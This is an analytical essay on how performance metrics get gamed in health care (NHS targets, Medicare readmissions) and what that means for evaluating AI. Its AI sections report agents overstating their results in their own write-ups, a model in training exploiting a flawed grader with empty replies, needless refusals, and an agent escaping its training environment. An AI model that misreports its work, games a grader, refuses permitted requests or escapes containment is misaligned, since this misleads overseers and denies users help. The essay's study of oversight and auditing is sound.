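A diagnosis can also remove a nursing home resident from a measure. Medicare's rating for the use of antipsychotic drugs leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are an accepted treatment. In *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs in Nursing Homes* (2021), the US health department's inspector general found that nearly a third of the residents whom homes had reported as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for treating it. Some of them may have had the illness without generating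 a claim, so this doesn't show that a third of the diagnoses were false, but inspectors can use the mismatch to choose which medical records to check.

### English waiting times and the missing audit

England's star ratings relied on waiting times that hospitals reported themselves. In 2002/03, official data showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals, saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours. In a survey, only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official national figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

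Patients may misremember how long they waited, and those who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Bevan and Hood also report that many hospitals' systems for recording the times were old and weak. The survey therefore can't show how much of the gap was deliberate. But the survey figure rose by 8 points in two years, which is some evidence that waits did get shorter, even though the official figures exaggerated how short they were.

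The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks of waiting lists for planned treatment at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. An earlier inquiry by the National Audit Office found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or longer. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records. Four of the nine trusts discovered the problem themselves, and the other five cases came to light only after outside pressure.

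Nobody checked the data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and say ministers had little reason to order an audit, because it might have cast doubt on the improvements they were announcing. Even the altered ambulance times came to light through a separate inquiry. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of performance data and more in-person visits. Nursing home staff often tip off visiting inspectors, and staff at the Bristol children's heart unit, where death rates were very high, were distressed by what was happening there. A visitor might have heard about such problems long before they were clear in the statistics.

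Schedulers and their supervisors at US veterans' hospitals similarly understated how long patients waited to see a doctor. Weisbrod (2025), in *Financial Rewards for Health Care Program Outcomes*, attributes this partly to weak outside monitoring. He also favours weaker rewards for measured performance, which reduce the motive to misreport and therefore the amount of misreporting an audit has to catch.

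### When an AI agent reports on its own work

An AI agent usually ends an hours-long task with a summary of what it did. If a company's dashboard counts the task as complete based on that summary, the agent is supplying the data on its own performance.

The research group Epoch AI compared such reports with measured results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have overestimated what the models had achieved. The study covered two models and one research problem, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate in ordinary work, and an overstated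 report doesn't prove intent to deceive.

For many tasks, independent evidence is easy to get. If an agent reports fixing a bug, the company can run tests that the agent did not write and could not change. If it reports sending a refund, the company can check the payment system's records. These sources resemble the hospital claims in the nursing home study, since they exist for another purpose. Research and advice are harder to check because they often leave no such record, so someone has to repeat part of the work.

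### Severity and difficulty labels

Companies also decide how serious each incident was. Suppose a developer classes 10 incidents in a quarter as serious. If staff relabel the four mildest as moderate, the number of serious incidents falls by 40% with no change in the AI system. The relabelling may be reasonable, for example if an early report turns out to be wrong.

The Norwegian test works here in reverse. Relabelling the mildest serious incidents as moderate raises the average harm among the remaining serious incidents. It probably raises the average among moderate incidents too, since the relabelled ones are likely to be worse than most of that group. An auditor who measured harm on a fixed scale, such as money lost or hours of disruption, could check whether both averages rose together. Real changes could produce the same pattern, so the auditor would still need to read the relabelled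 cases.

A company might fairly argue that its agent fails more often because customers give it harder tasks, and report failures relative to the number expected. If the company also labels the difficulty, it can turn a ratio of 1.2 into 1.0 by labelling tasks as harder, as the hospital did with diagnoses. Fixing the labels before the agent starts work would prevent staff from adjusting them to excuse failures.

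### Errors by automated graders

An automated grader's error rate can be larger than the rate it is meant to measure. Suppose 2% of an AI model's 10,000 conversations contain a harmful answer. The grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The company then releases a new model that gives half as many harmful answers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 200 | 100 |
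| Harmful conversations flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 490 | 495 |
| Reported rate | 6.7% | 5.85% |

The true rate has fallen by half, but the reported rate has fallen by only an eighth. If the company knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the old model, this gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a random sample of conversations, including ones the grader did not flag. The company has to repeat the labelling for each new model. If the new model's style raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the reported rate would be about 6.8%, and the old correction would give a true rate of 2.2% instead of 1%.

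AI graders can be fairly accurate when the criteria are specific. For OpenAI's *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had doctors write criteria for judging answers to health questions, then compared an AI grader's decisions with those of doctors. The grader agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. That level of agreement is reasonable for routine scoring, although doctors and a grader can make the same mistake.

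Average accuracy can also hide a weakness that a model will learn to exploit in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested graders that compare an answer with a correct reference answer. The graders often accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a single colon or a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce only such openings, because the grader was rewarding them. They then trained a grader on examples of these empty replies, which largely fixed the fault. A company that trains a model on a grader and also reports that grader's scores is like a hospital whose coding staff audit their own coding.

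### Outside auditors for AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before those standards are settled.

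Medicare's auditors start from the diagnoses that insurers submitted, which makes sense because insurers gain by reporting too many. But an AI company gains by reporting too few incidents, so an auditor who checked only the company's list could confirm every entry and still miss the unreported ones. The auditor therefore has to draw a sample from all conversations and agent runs, and the company must not choose it.

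The sample must also be large enough to catch rare incidents. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an unreported incident, a random sample of 201 has only an 18% chance of including any, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Auditors could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations where harm is likely, such as those that end in a complaint, as long as they also sample the rest.

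Auditors would also need the history of the company's figures: each change to a definition, each relabelled incident with the reason for it, and the human labels used to test the automated graders. Without these, an auditor can confirm that a rate was calculated correctly but not that it is comparable with last quarter's. Records held by others would help auditors find what the company missed. A business that uses the model may have its own refund records, complaints and security reports, much as hospitals had records of falls that nursing homes did not report.

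Privacy limits how much of this an auditor can read, and companies will want to protect security details and trade secrets. Auditors could work on the company's premises, where they could also talk to staff, and take away only their findings. But companies will hire their own auditors, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the method, sample size and error rate of each audit would let outsiders judge how thorough it was.

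## When one outcome displaces another: readmissions and deaths

An audit can confirm that a hospital counted its readmissions correctly, but not that patients were better off with fewer of them. A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for discharge, or by turning away patients who need to be readmitted. Turning them away would probably increase deaths, so deaths can serve as a balancing measure, a second indicator that would worsen if the hospital improved the first by harmful means. Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program shows why such a measure is needed and how hard it can be to interpret.

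### How the penalty works

Roughly a fifth of Medicare hospital stays lead to another within 30 days, and hospitals used to earn money from these returns, as Ody and Cutler (2019) note in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*. Congress created a penalty for excess readmissions in March 2010, and Medicare began to apply it in October 2012 for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. According to MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), the maximum penalty rose from 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care to 3% in October 2014, and Medicare later added chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements. In 2018, 81% of hospitals lost money to the penalty, on average $217,000 each. That was a small part of their income, but each heart failure readmission above the expected number cost a hospital almost five times as much as the original stay.

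The penalty depends on a hospital's excess readmission ratio and applies whenever that ratio is above 1. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* (Suter, Li and colleagues, 2014) explains the underlying model. The model predicts how many of the hospital's patients will return, given the hospital's own record and the patients' age, sex and illnesses. It then estimates how many would return if an average hospital treated the same patients. Dividing the first number by the second gives the ratio. If a hospital discharges 200 heart failure patients and the two numbers are 50 and 46, its ratio is 1.09.

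A patient who dies can't be readmitted. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 similar heart failure patients. At the first, 10 die in hospital and 18 of the 90 survivors return, a readmission rate of 20%. The second saves five patients who would have died at the first, but these five are very ill and four of them return. Its rate is 22 out of 95, or 23%, so it looks worse because it kept more people alive. Statisticians call death and readmission competing risks, because one can prevent the other. Glance, Li and Dick (2017), in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, call the first hospital's advantage a "death bonus". Risk adjustment would remove it only if the model accounted for how ill the extra survivors were. Medicare rewards low mortality through another programme, but with much less money.

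### How far readmissions fell

Between 2010 and 2016, unadjusted readmission rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, according to MedPAC. Rates for conditions outside the programme fell by an average of 0.7 points. MedPAC concluded that the penalties caused part of the decline.

Some of the decline in the risk-adjusted rates came from a change to the claim form. From January 2011, hospitals could list more diagnoses, which made patients look sicker and so lowered the adjusted rates. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, recalculated the rates from before and after the change using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. With all diagnoses, adjusted readmissions fell by 1.04 points a year more after March 2010 than before. With only nine,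 the difference was 0.54 points, which is 48% smaller. The new form explains the timing, so hospitals don't seem to have been gaming the measure.

That still left a fall of 1.35 points over 30 months, but readmissions fell by about as much at small rural hospitals that were exempt from the penalties. Readmissions for other conditions fell by fewer points, but those conditions started with lower rates, and the percentage reductions did not differ significantly. Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* also found no larger fall at hospitals that depended more on Medicare, although they had more to lose.

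Waters and colleagues also point to regression to the mean. Some hospitals had high ratios partly through bad luck and would have improved the next time anyway. Among hospitals with heart failure ratios above 1 when Medicare set the first penalties, the average fell from 1.086 to 1.038 over the next three years. Among the others it rose from 0.917 to 0.957. The averages had moved almost identically in an earlier period, before the programme, from 1.089 to 1.044 and from 0.915 to 0.948. Regression to the mean accounts for 74% to 87% of the improvement at penalised hospitals, so the fact that they improved most is weak evidence that the penalties worked. It doesn't explain the national decline, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out across all hospitals.

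### Patients who came back without being readmitted

A patient can return to hospital without counting as a readmission. Emergency staff may treat the patient and send them home, or the hospital may keep them for observation, a short stay that Medicare pays for as outpatient care. Observation patients sometimes share wards and doctors with inpatients.

*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) studied about 9 million hospital stays. By the usual definition, readmissions for the three original conditions fell by 1.48 points between the period before the programme and the years after penalties began. When the team counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns, the fall was 0.66 points. By the usual definition, readmissions also fell 0.35 points more for these conditions than for others, but this difference disappeared when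 observation stays were included.

Hospitals relabelling returning patients would not fully explain these results. When the team counted observation stays only as returns, the three conditions still improved by 0.31 points more than the others. This difference disappeared only when the team also included observation patients among those who might return. Much of the problem is therefore that the measure gradually stopped covering some kinds of patient. At 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California, the share of stays that met the definition for public reporting fell from 68.6% in 2010–11 to 58.7% in 2015–17. *Multiyear Rehospitalization Rates and Hospital Outcomes in an Integrated Health Care System* (Escobar, Plimier and colleagues, 2019) found that adjusted deaths and readmissions both fell at these hospitals, so hospitals can reduce the two together.

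Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, counted every kind of return. From January 2012 to September 2015, readmissions fell by about one per 100 patients discharged. Emergency visits and observation stays each rose by about one per 100, so total returns went up.

That study has no data from before the programme, so it can't show that the penalties caused the shift. MedPAC found that emergency visits after discharge grew about as fast for conditions outside the programme as for those in it, and that emergency visits also grew among people who had not recently been in hospital. Medicare's auditors had also begun to challenge short inpatient stays, which gave hospitals another reason to use observation. MedPAC concluded that observation stays offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions. Treating a mild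 case without admission may also be better for the patient.

The measure still leaves these visits out. At one Milwaukee medical centre between 2015 and 2023, they made up 27% of all returns within 30 days, according to Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*.

### Whether more patients died

The dispute over deaths began with a 2017 study of 115,000 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. After the penalties began, the adjusted 30-day death rate in the study rose from 7.2% to 8.6% and the one-year rate rose from 31.3% to 36.3%, according to HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates*. The hospitals had volunteered for a quality register, so they may not have been typical.

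Two 2018 studies used national data on patients aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare and reached opposite conclusions about deaths within 30 days of discharge. They are *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues) and *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues). The table gives changes in percentage points.

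| | Khera and colleagues | Wadhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2006 to December 2014 | April 2005 to March 2015 |
| Hospital stays | 9.2 million | 8.3 million |
| Method | Fit a trend line to monthly death rates and test whether it bends when Congress created the programme or when penalties began | Average the death rate over four 30-month periods and compare later changes with the change between the first two |
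| Heart failure | Rising before the programme, no significant bend | +0.27 before, +0.49 after the announcement, +0.52 after penalties began |
| Pneumonia | Rising before the programme, no significant bend | +0.04, then +0.26, then +0.44 |
| Heart attack | Flat throughout | +0.18, then −0.08, then no significant change |

The two studies' heart failure results are closer than their conclusions. Averaging the trend lines from Khera and colleagues over the same 30-month periods shows that deaths rose 0.09 points faster after the announcement than before it. Wadhera and colleagues put this acceleration at 0.22 points, which is just within the Khera study's margin of error. The Khera study's "no significant bend" therefore doesn't rule out the increase that Wadhera and colleagues found.

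The studies do disagree about pneumonia. The same conversion gives a slight slowdown in the rise in deaths after the announcement, while the other study found an acceleration of 0.22 points. Part of the difference comes from the years before the programme, when deaths were rising by about 0.15 points per 30 months in one study but only 0.04 in the other. A flatter baseline makes any later rise look like a bigger change.

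Both studies' results also depend on how well they adjust for illness. The raw share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014. After adjustment, the trend lines in Khera and colleagues show a total rise of only about 0.6 points, which implies that most of the raw increase came from patients being sicker. Some patients may only have appeared sicker because hospitals were recording more diagnoses. But MedPAC thinks some of the increase in illness was real, since heart failure admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016 as doctors treated milder cases outside hospital.

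Counting only deaths after discharge can also mislead, because if hospitals keep more very ill patients alive until they leave, some deaths move from the hospital to the following weeks. The share of heart failure patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% over the same years. The share who died either in hospital or within 30 days of leaving rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, half the increase in deaths after discharge alone. Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission and found no significant increase for any of the three conditions after penalties began.

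One result in Khera and colleagues is less reassuring than their conclusion. The in-hospital death rate after a heart attack had been falling by 0.021 percentage points a month, but it stopped falling for the 30 months after the announcement. If the decline had continued, the rate would have been about 0.6 points lower by the end of that period. The decline in the in-hospital death rate for heart failure also stalled. Both changes were statistically significant, although there was no such change in the trend for deaths in hospital and after discharge combined. It isn't clear why a penalty for readmissions would affect deaths during the first stay.

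Other studies have compared hospitals instead of national averages. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes its author's study of hospitals that were more and less likely to face a penalty. The study predicted that likelihood from hospitals' characteristics in 2006–07, to avoid mistaking regression to the mean for improvement. Hospitals under more pressure had a lower death rate for heart attacks, by about 1.3 percentage points after a year, with no meaningful effect for heart failure or pneumonia. MedPAC found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions also tended to have larger falls in deaths.

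Waters and colleagues examined Medicare's three hospital programmes together in 14 states and found that trends in deaths worsened. Heart failure deaths fell by 2.6 per 1,000 in the year before the announcement and rose by 0.5 per 1,000 in the year after penalties began. But the decline in stroke deaths, which the programmes did not target, also slowed, and patients outside Medicare had similar trends. Something other than the penalties may therefore have affected all these groups.

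The evidence makes a large increase in total deaths unlikely, but some heart failure or pneumonia patients may still have died because a hospital didn't readmit them. Wadhera and colleagues found that most of the increase in deaths after discharge was among people who weren't readmitted. This could have happened because hospitals turned away patients who needed a bed, or because more dying patients chose to stay at home. Medicare's payment records don't routinely show who made that choice. Penn LDI suggests repeating the analysis at hospitals exempt from the penalties, where a similar rise would point to a cause other than the programme.

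### Combining deaths and readmissions

Counting a death as a failure too is one way to remove the death bonus. Glance and colleagues tested this with 344,565 hospital admissions in New York State. Their composite was the share of patients who died in hospital or were readmitted within seven days. They used seven days instead of thirty so that deaths and readmissions would be about equally common and neither would dominate.

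Of the 164 hospitals that were average on readmissions alone, 23 became high performers on the composite and 11 became low performers. Five of the 24 low performers on readmissions moved up to average. No hospital moved between low and high. The two measures agreed least for heart attacks, where 16 hospitals moved from average to high.

The study shows that the choice of measure affects which hospitals would be penalised, but it doesn't show that the composite identifies better hospitals. Glance and colleagues assumed that it does and had no independent evidence of quality to test that assumption against. The composite also misses deaths at home, and it counts a death and a readmission as equally bad. A hospital with ten more deaths and ten fewer readmissions than last year would have the same score.

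### Harmful answers and needless refusals

An AI developer faces a similar trade-off when it decides how cautious a model should be. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful compliance and the worst possible score on over-refusal, so each rate is a balancing measure for the other.

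Two examples from earlier sections show how improving one outcome can worsen another. The stricter classifier on Claude Fable 5 lowered its coding score, and judging whether that was worthwhile would also require knowing how many more harmful requests the classifier stopped. OpenAI could have raised GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content by training the model to refuse permitted translations, and only a measure of over-refusal would have detected those unnecessary refusals.

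A single combined score can hide the exchange. Suppose a developer tests two models on the same requests and averages the two rates.

| | Old model | New model | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Average | 5% | 4.5% | |

The new model has a better average even though it fulfils more than twice as many harmful requests. With separate limits, the developer would reject it. Giving harmful compliance three times the weight would also lead the developer to reject it, because the old model would score 3.5% and the new one 4.75%. But the developer would then prefer a model that fulfilled 1% of harmful requests and refused 10.9% of harmless ones, because it would score just under 3.5%. Any fixed set of weights lets a developer offset a worse result on one rate with a better one on the other. Separate limits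 prevent this only once a rate reaches its limit, so reviewers still need to see both rates.

Counting all mistakes together in ordinary traffic is worse, because harmful requests may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the old model makes 7,994 mistakes and the new one 4,001. Even if the new model fulfilled all 100 harmful requests, its total would rise only to 4,096. Glance and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a time window in which their two outcomes were about equally common. A developer can avoid it by calculating a separate error rate for each type of request.

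Competing risks in the strict sense arise with AI agents that carry out long tasks. An agent that gives up halfway through a task can't delete the wrong file later on. If a new version abandons more tasks, its rate of harmful actions per task may fall even though it is no more careful at any step. The developer can check for this by reporting completed tasks alongside harmful actions and comparing how often the two versions make mistakes at the same stage of the same tasks.

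Developers can measure these trade-offs much more directly than Medicare could. Nearly every large hospital faced the penalty at once, while their patients were also changing. A developer can give the old and new models identical requests and score both with the same grader. If the grader changes, the developer can rescore the old model's answers with the new one, much as Ody and colleagues recalculated every year's readmissions using the same number of diagnoses. These tests can't show how users will respond, for example by rewording a refused request until the model accepts it.

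The developer also has to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may answer a harmless medical question with two vague sentences and advice to see a doctor. If the grader looks only for explicit refusals, this answer counts as neither harmful nor a refusal, just as an observation stay counts as neither a readmission nor a successful recovery at home. Training a model to refuse less often could therefore produce more vague answers without helping more people. To detect this, graders would have to check whether each harmless request received a useful answer, and count vague replies and transfers to another model separately.

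## Targets, thresholds and deadlines

Separate limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal turn a score into a pass or a fail. Governments have run health services with cut-offs like these for decades, usually with a deadline for providers to meet them. Managers can use a cut-off to judge what counts as good enough, but it also changes where extra effort is rewarded.

### Crowding and ratchets

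Suppose four clinics see 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their patients on time, and the government sets a target of 75%. The two clinics below it have a reason to improve. The two above it can move staff to other work until they also see only 75% on time. If all four end up at the target, the average is still 75%, although twice as many clinics pass. Bevan and Hood call this movement towards the target a threshold effect.

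To stop the best clinic from slipping, the government might base the clinic's next target on its latest result. Suppose this clinic can see at most 90% of patients on time. It earns a bonus in each year that it meets its target, and each new target is one point above its last result. If it goes straight to 90%, its next target is 91% and it never earns another bonus. If it starts at 75% and does only what each target requires, it earns a bonus for 16 years. This incentive to hold back is called the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers knew it well, and Bevan and Hood quote a description of a wise one, who "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Researchers found clear ratchet effects in the cost targets of British health care in the 1990s.

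Individual targets based on past results give good performers a reason to hold back. A single target for everyone removes that reason, but also removes the best clinic's reason to stay above 75%. Paying for every additional point of performance would avoid both problems, but a sliding scale doesn't give the public or a manager a simple standard to enforce.

### Waiting times under the star ratings

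England's star ratings used cut-offs with serious consequences. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that in 2001 a minister called the 12 hospital trusts with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Scotland and Wales also had waiting-time targets but did not rank their hospitals, which allows a natural comparison with England.

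The target for March 2003 was that nobody should have waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. England recorded almost no one who had waited longer, compared with 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Some English trusts had altered their lists, but only falsification on a very large scale could have produced a gap of this size. Scotland's true percentage was also higher than 10%, because its published figures left out many patients who were waiting. A study that Bevan and Hamblin cite found that differences in total funding did not explain why England did better.

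They attribute the effect mainly to reputation, drawing on work by Judith Hibbard, who studies how people use performance data. In an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, she found that those with publicly reported results made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that received their results privately or not at all. Patients did not switch hospitals, so managers were protecting reputation rather than market share. Hibbard proposed that a measurement system has an effect only if it ranks providers, reaches a wide public, is easy to understand and is followed by further reports. The star ratings met all these conditions, but they also threatened chief executives' jobs, and the comparison between countries can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of reputation.

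### The eight-minute ambulance target

All four UK countries adopted the same ambulance target, though with different deadlines for meeting it. Crews had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. Only England included the target in a ranking. The table gives results for England's 31 ambulance trusts (32 in the first year), which came under the star ratings in 2002. The last column covers less urgent calls, for which the ratings had no eight-minute target.

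| Year | Trusts reaching 75% of category A calls in 8 minutes | Lowest and highest trust | Trusts reaching 75% of other calls in 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 42% and 87% | 1 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 57% and 88% | 1 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 67% and 86% | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 56% and 87% | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 68% and 88% | 1 |

Reported performance improved greatly where the target applied but barely improved elsewhere. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland stayed below 60% in the mid-2000s. Wales missed its target, lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and missed the lower targets as well.

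Bevan and Hood read the English results as a threshold effect, with trusts trying to meet the 75% target but not exceed it. The table supports only part of this. Many trusts scored just above 75%, but the best result was as high at the end as at the start, so there is no sign that the top performer let its service decline.

An eight-minute cut-off also divides patients into those whom an ambulance can reach in time to improve the score and those whom it can't, such as a patient who is nine minutes away whatever the crew does. Staff commonly felt that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. Medically, nothing special happens at eight minutes, and every minute of delay matters. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes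 would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. England limited the neglect of late calls by adding a target that 95% of category A calls should get a response within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural areas.

Some trusts met the target by changing their records. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, plotted how many calls each trust answered at each response time. If times were honestly recorded, the number of calls should decline unevenly past eight minutes. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. To test whether a gap was more than chance, the inspectors fitted a line to the counts between seven and eight minutes, extended it by a minute, and compared the predicted number of calls with the recorded number. About a third of trusts had "corrected" times. Spikes could also occur without dishonesty. One trust had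 them at every whole minute because its staff wrote down rounded times.

The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. That is reasonable for corrected times, but the inspectors' method could not detect two problems that Bevan and Hamblin consider more worrying. Trusts had no common definition of a life-threatening call, and the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Trusts also started the clock at different points. Some may have met the target by moving ambulances from the countryside to towns, which shortens the average response time but makes rural patients wait longer.

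The gaming continued after the inspectors exposed it. A 2006 audit found inaccurate response times at six of the 31 trusts, some of which had changed the category of calls afterwards to fit the response time. In Wiltshire, control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although the inspectors had identified that service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

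### The four-hour target in emergency departments

English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. Between April and June 2004, the official figure was 5.3%, even though more people were coming. Patient surveys showed a smaller improvement, but the National Audit Office found that patients were more satisfied with the shorter visits.

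Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals made their figures look better. Departures peaked at the four-hour mark, though less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. A related target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

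Gruber, Hoe and Stoye nevertheless found that the four-hour target saved lives, using the bunching to estimate its effect in their 2018 paper, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They fitted a smooth curve to waiting times well away from four hours to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, then compared patients' actual outcomes with the outcomes expected without it. Affected patients waited 19 minutes less on average, and their mortality was 14% lower. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients, in some cases probably because admission was a quick way to end the recorded wait.

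Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have reduced deaths. To tell which, the researchers compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits were the more likely cause. The estimates depend on the assumption that waiting times would have followed a smooth curve without the target. But false departure times alone would be unlikely to reduce deaths, so at least some of the bunching probably reflects patients whom staff treated sooner.

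A target can save lives despite gaming if the real changes it causes do more good than the tricks do harm. Suppose 100 patients would have waited five hours. Staff treat 70 of them within four hours, falsify the times of 20 and rush 10 into beds they don't need. The official figures then show 100 successes, although only 70 patients have had faster care as intended. The harm can also outweigh the good, as at the eye clinic that cancelled follow-ups, so researchers have to measure patients' outcomes as well as how much the figures are distorted.

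### League tables since 2025

England awarded its last star ratings in 2005 and returned to public rankings in September 2025, when NHS England began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts. A trust in deficit can't reach the top two of the four performance groups, however well it treats patients. This rule adds a cut-off at financial balance, and managers have some discretion over what they spend and when.

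The tables meet Hibbard's conditions, so the earlier evidence suggests that trusts will take them seriously. It is harder to tell whether care has improved as a result. For example, more eye patients were starting treatment on time by March 2026, but the government was also pursuing other policies on waiting times. Comparing England with Scotland and Wales would again be a better test than comparing England with its own past.

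### Pass marks for AI systems

A pass mark for releasing an AI model can have the same effects. If a model may fulfil no more than 3% of harmful requests, cutting the rate from 3.1% to 2.9% allows the company to release it, while cutting it from 2.9% to 1% makes no difference to that decision. The company might even let the rate rise from 1% to 3% if that made the model more helpful. A rule that each model must be at least as safe as the last would prevent this, but a company that expected such a rule would have a reason not to release a model much safer than required.

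Reviewers can use the inspectors' method and look at the raw scores as well as the passes. If a company's models repeatedly score just inside a limit, the company may have stopped improving them once they passed, or it may have retested and adjusted them until they did. Reviewers can check cut-offs for single conversations in the same way. If a customer-service agent has to transfer unresolved cases to a person within five minutes, many transfers at 4 minutes 55 seconds would be a reason to read those conversations.

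### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

An ambitious current proposal for an AI threshold would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made it in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Their main reason, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

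Altman and Brockman want companies to adopt the same limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and they wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify a number for this threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

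Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

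loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one process, prediction, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's results, even though this gave competitors information. Models' losses, which measure their prediction error, have continued to track progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

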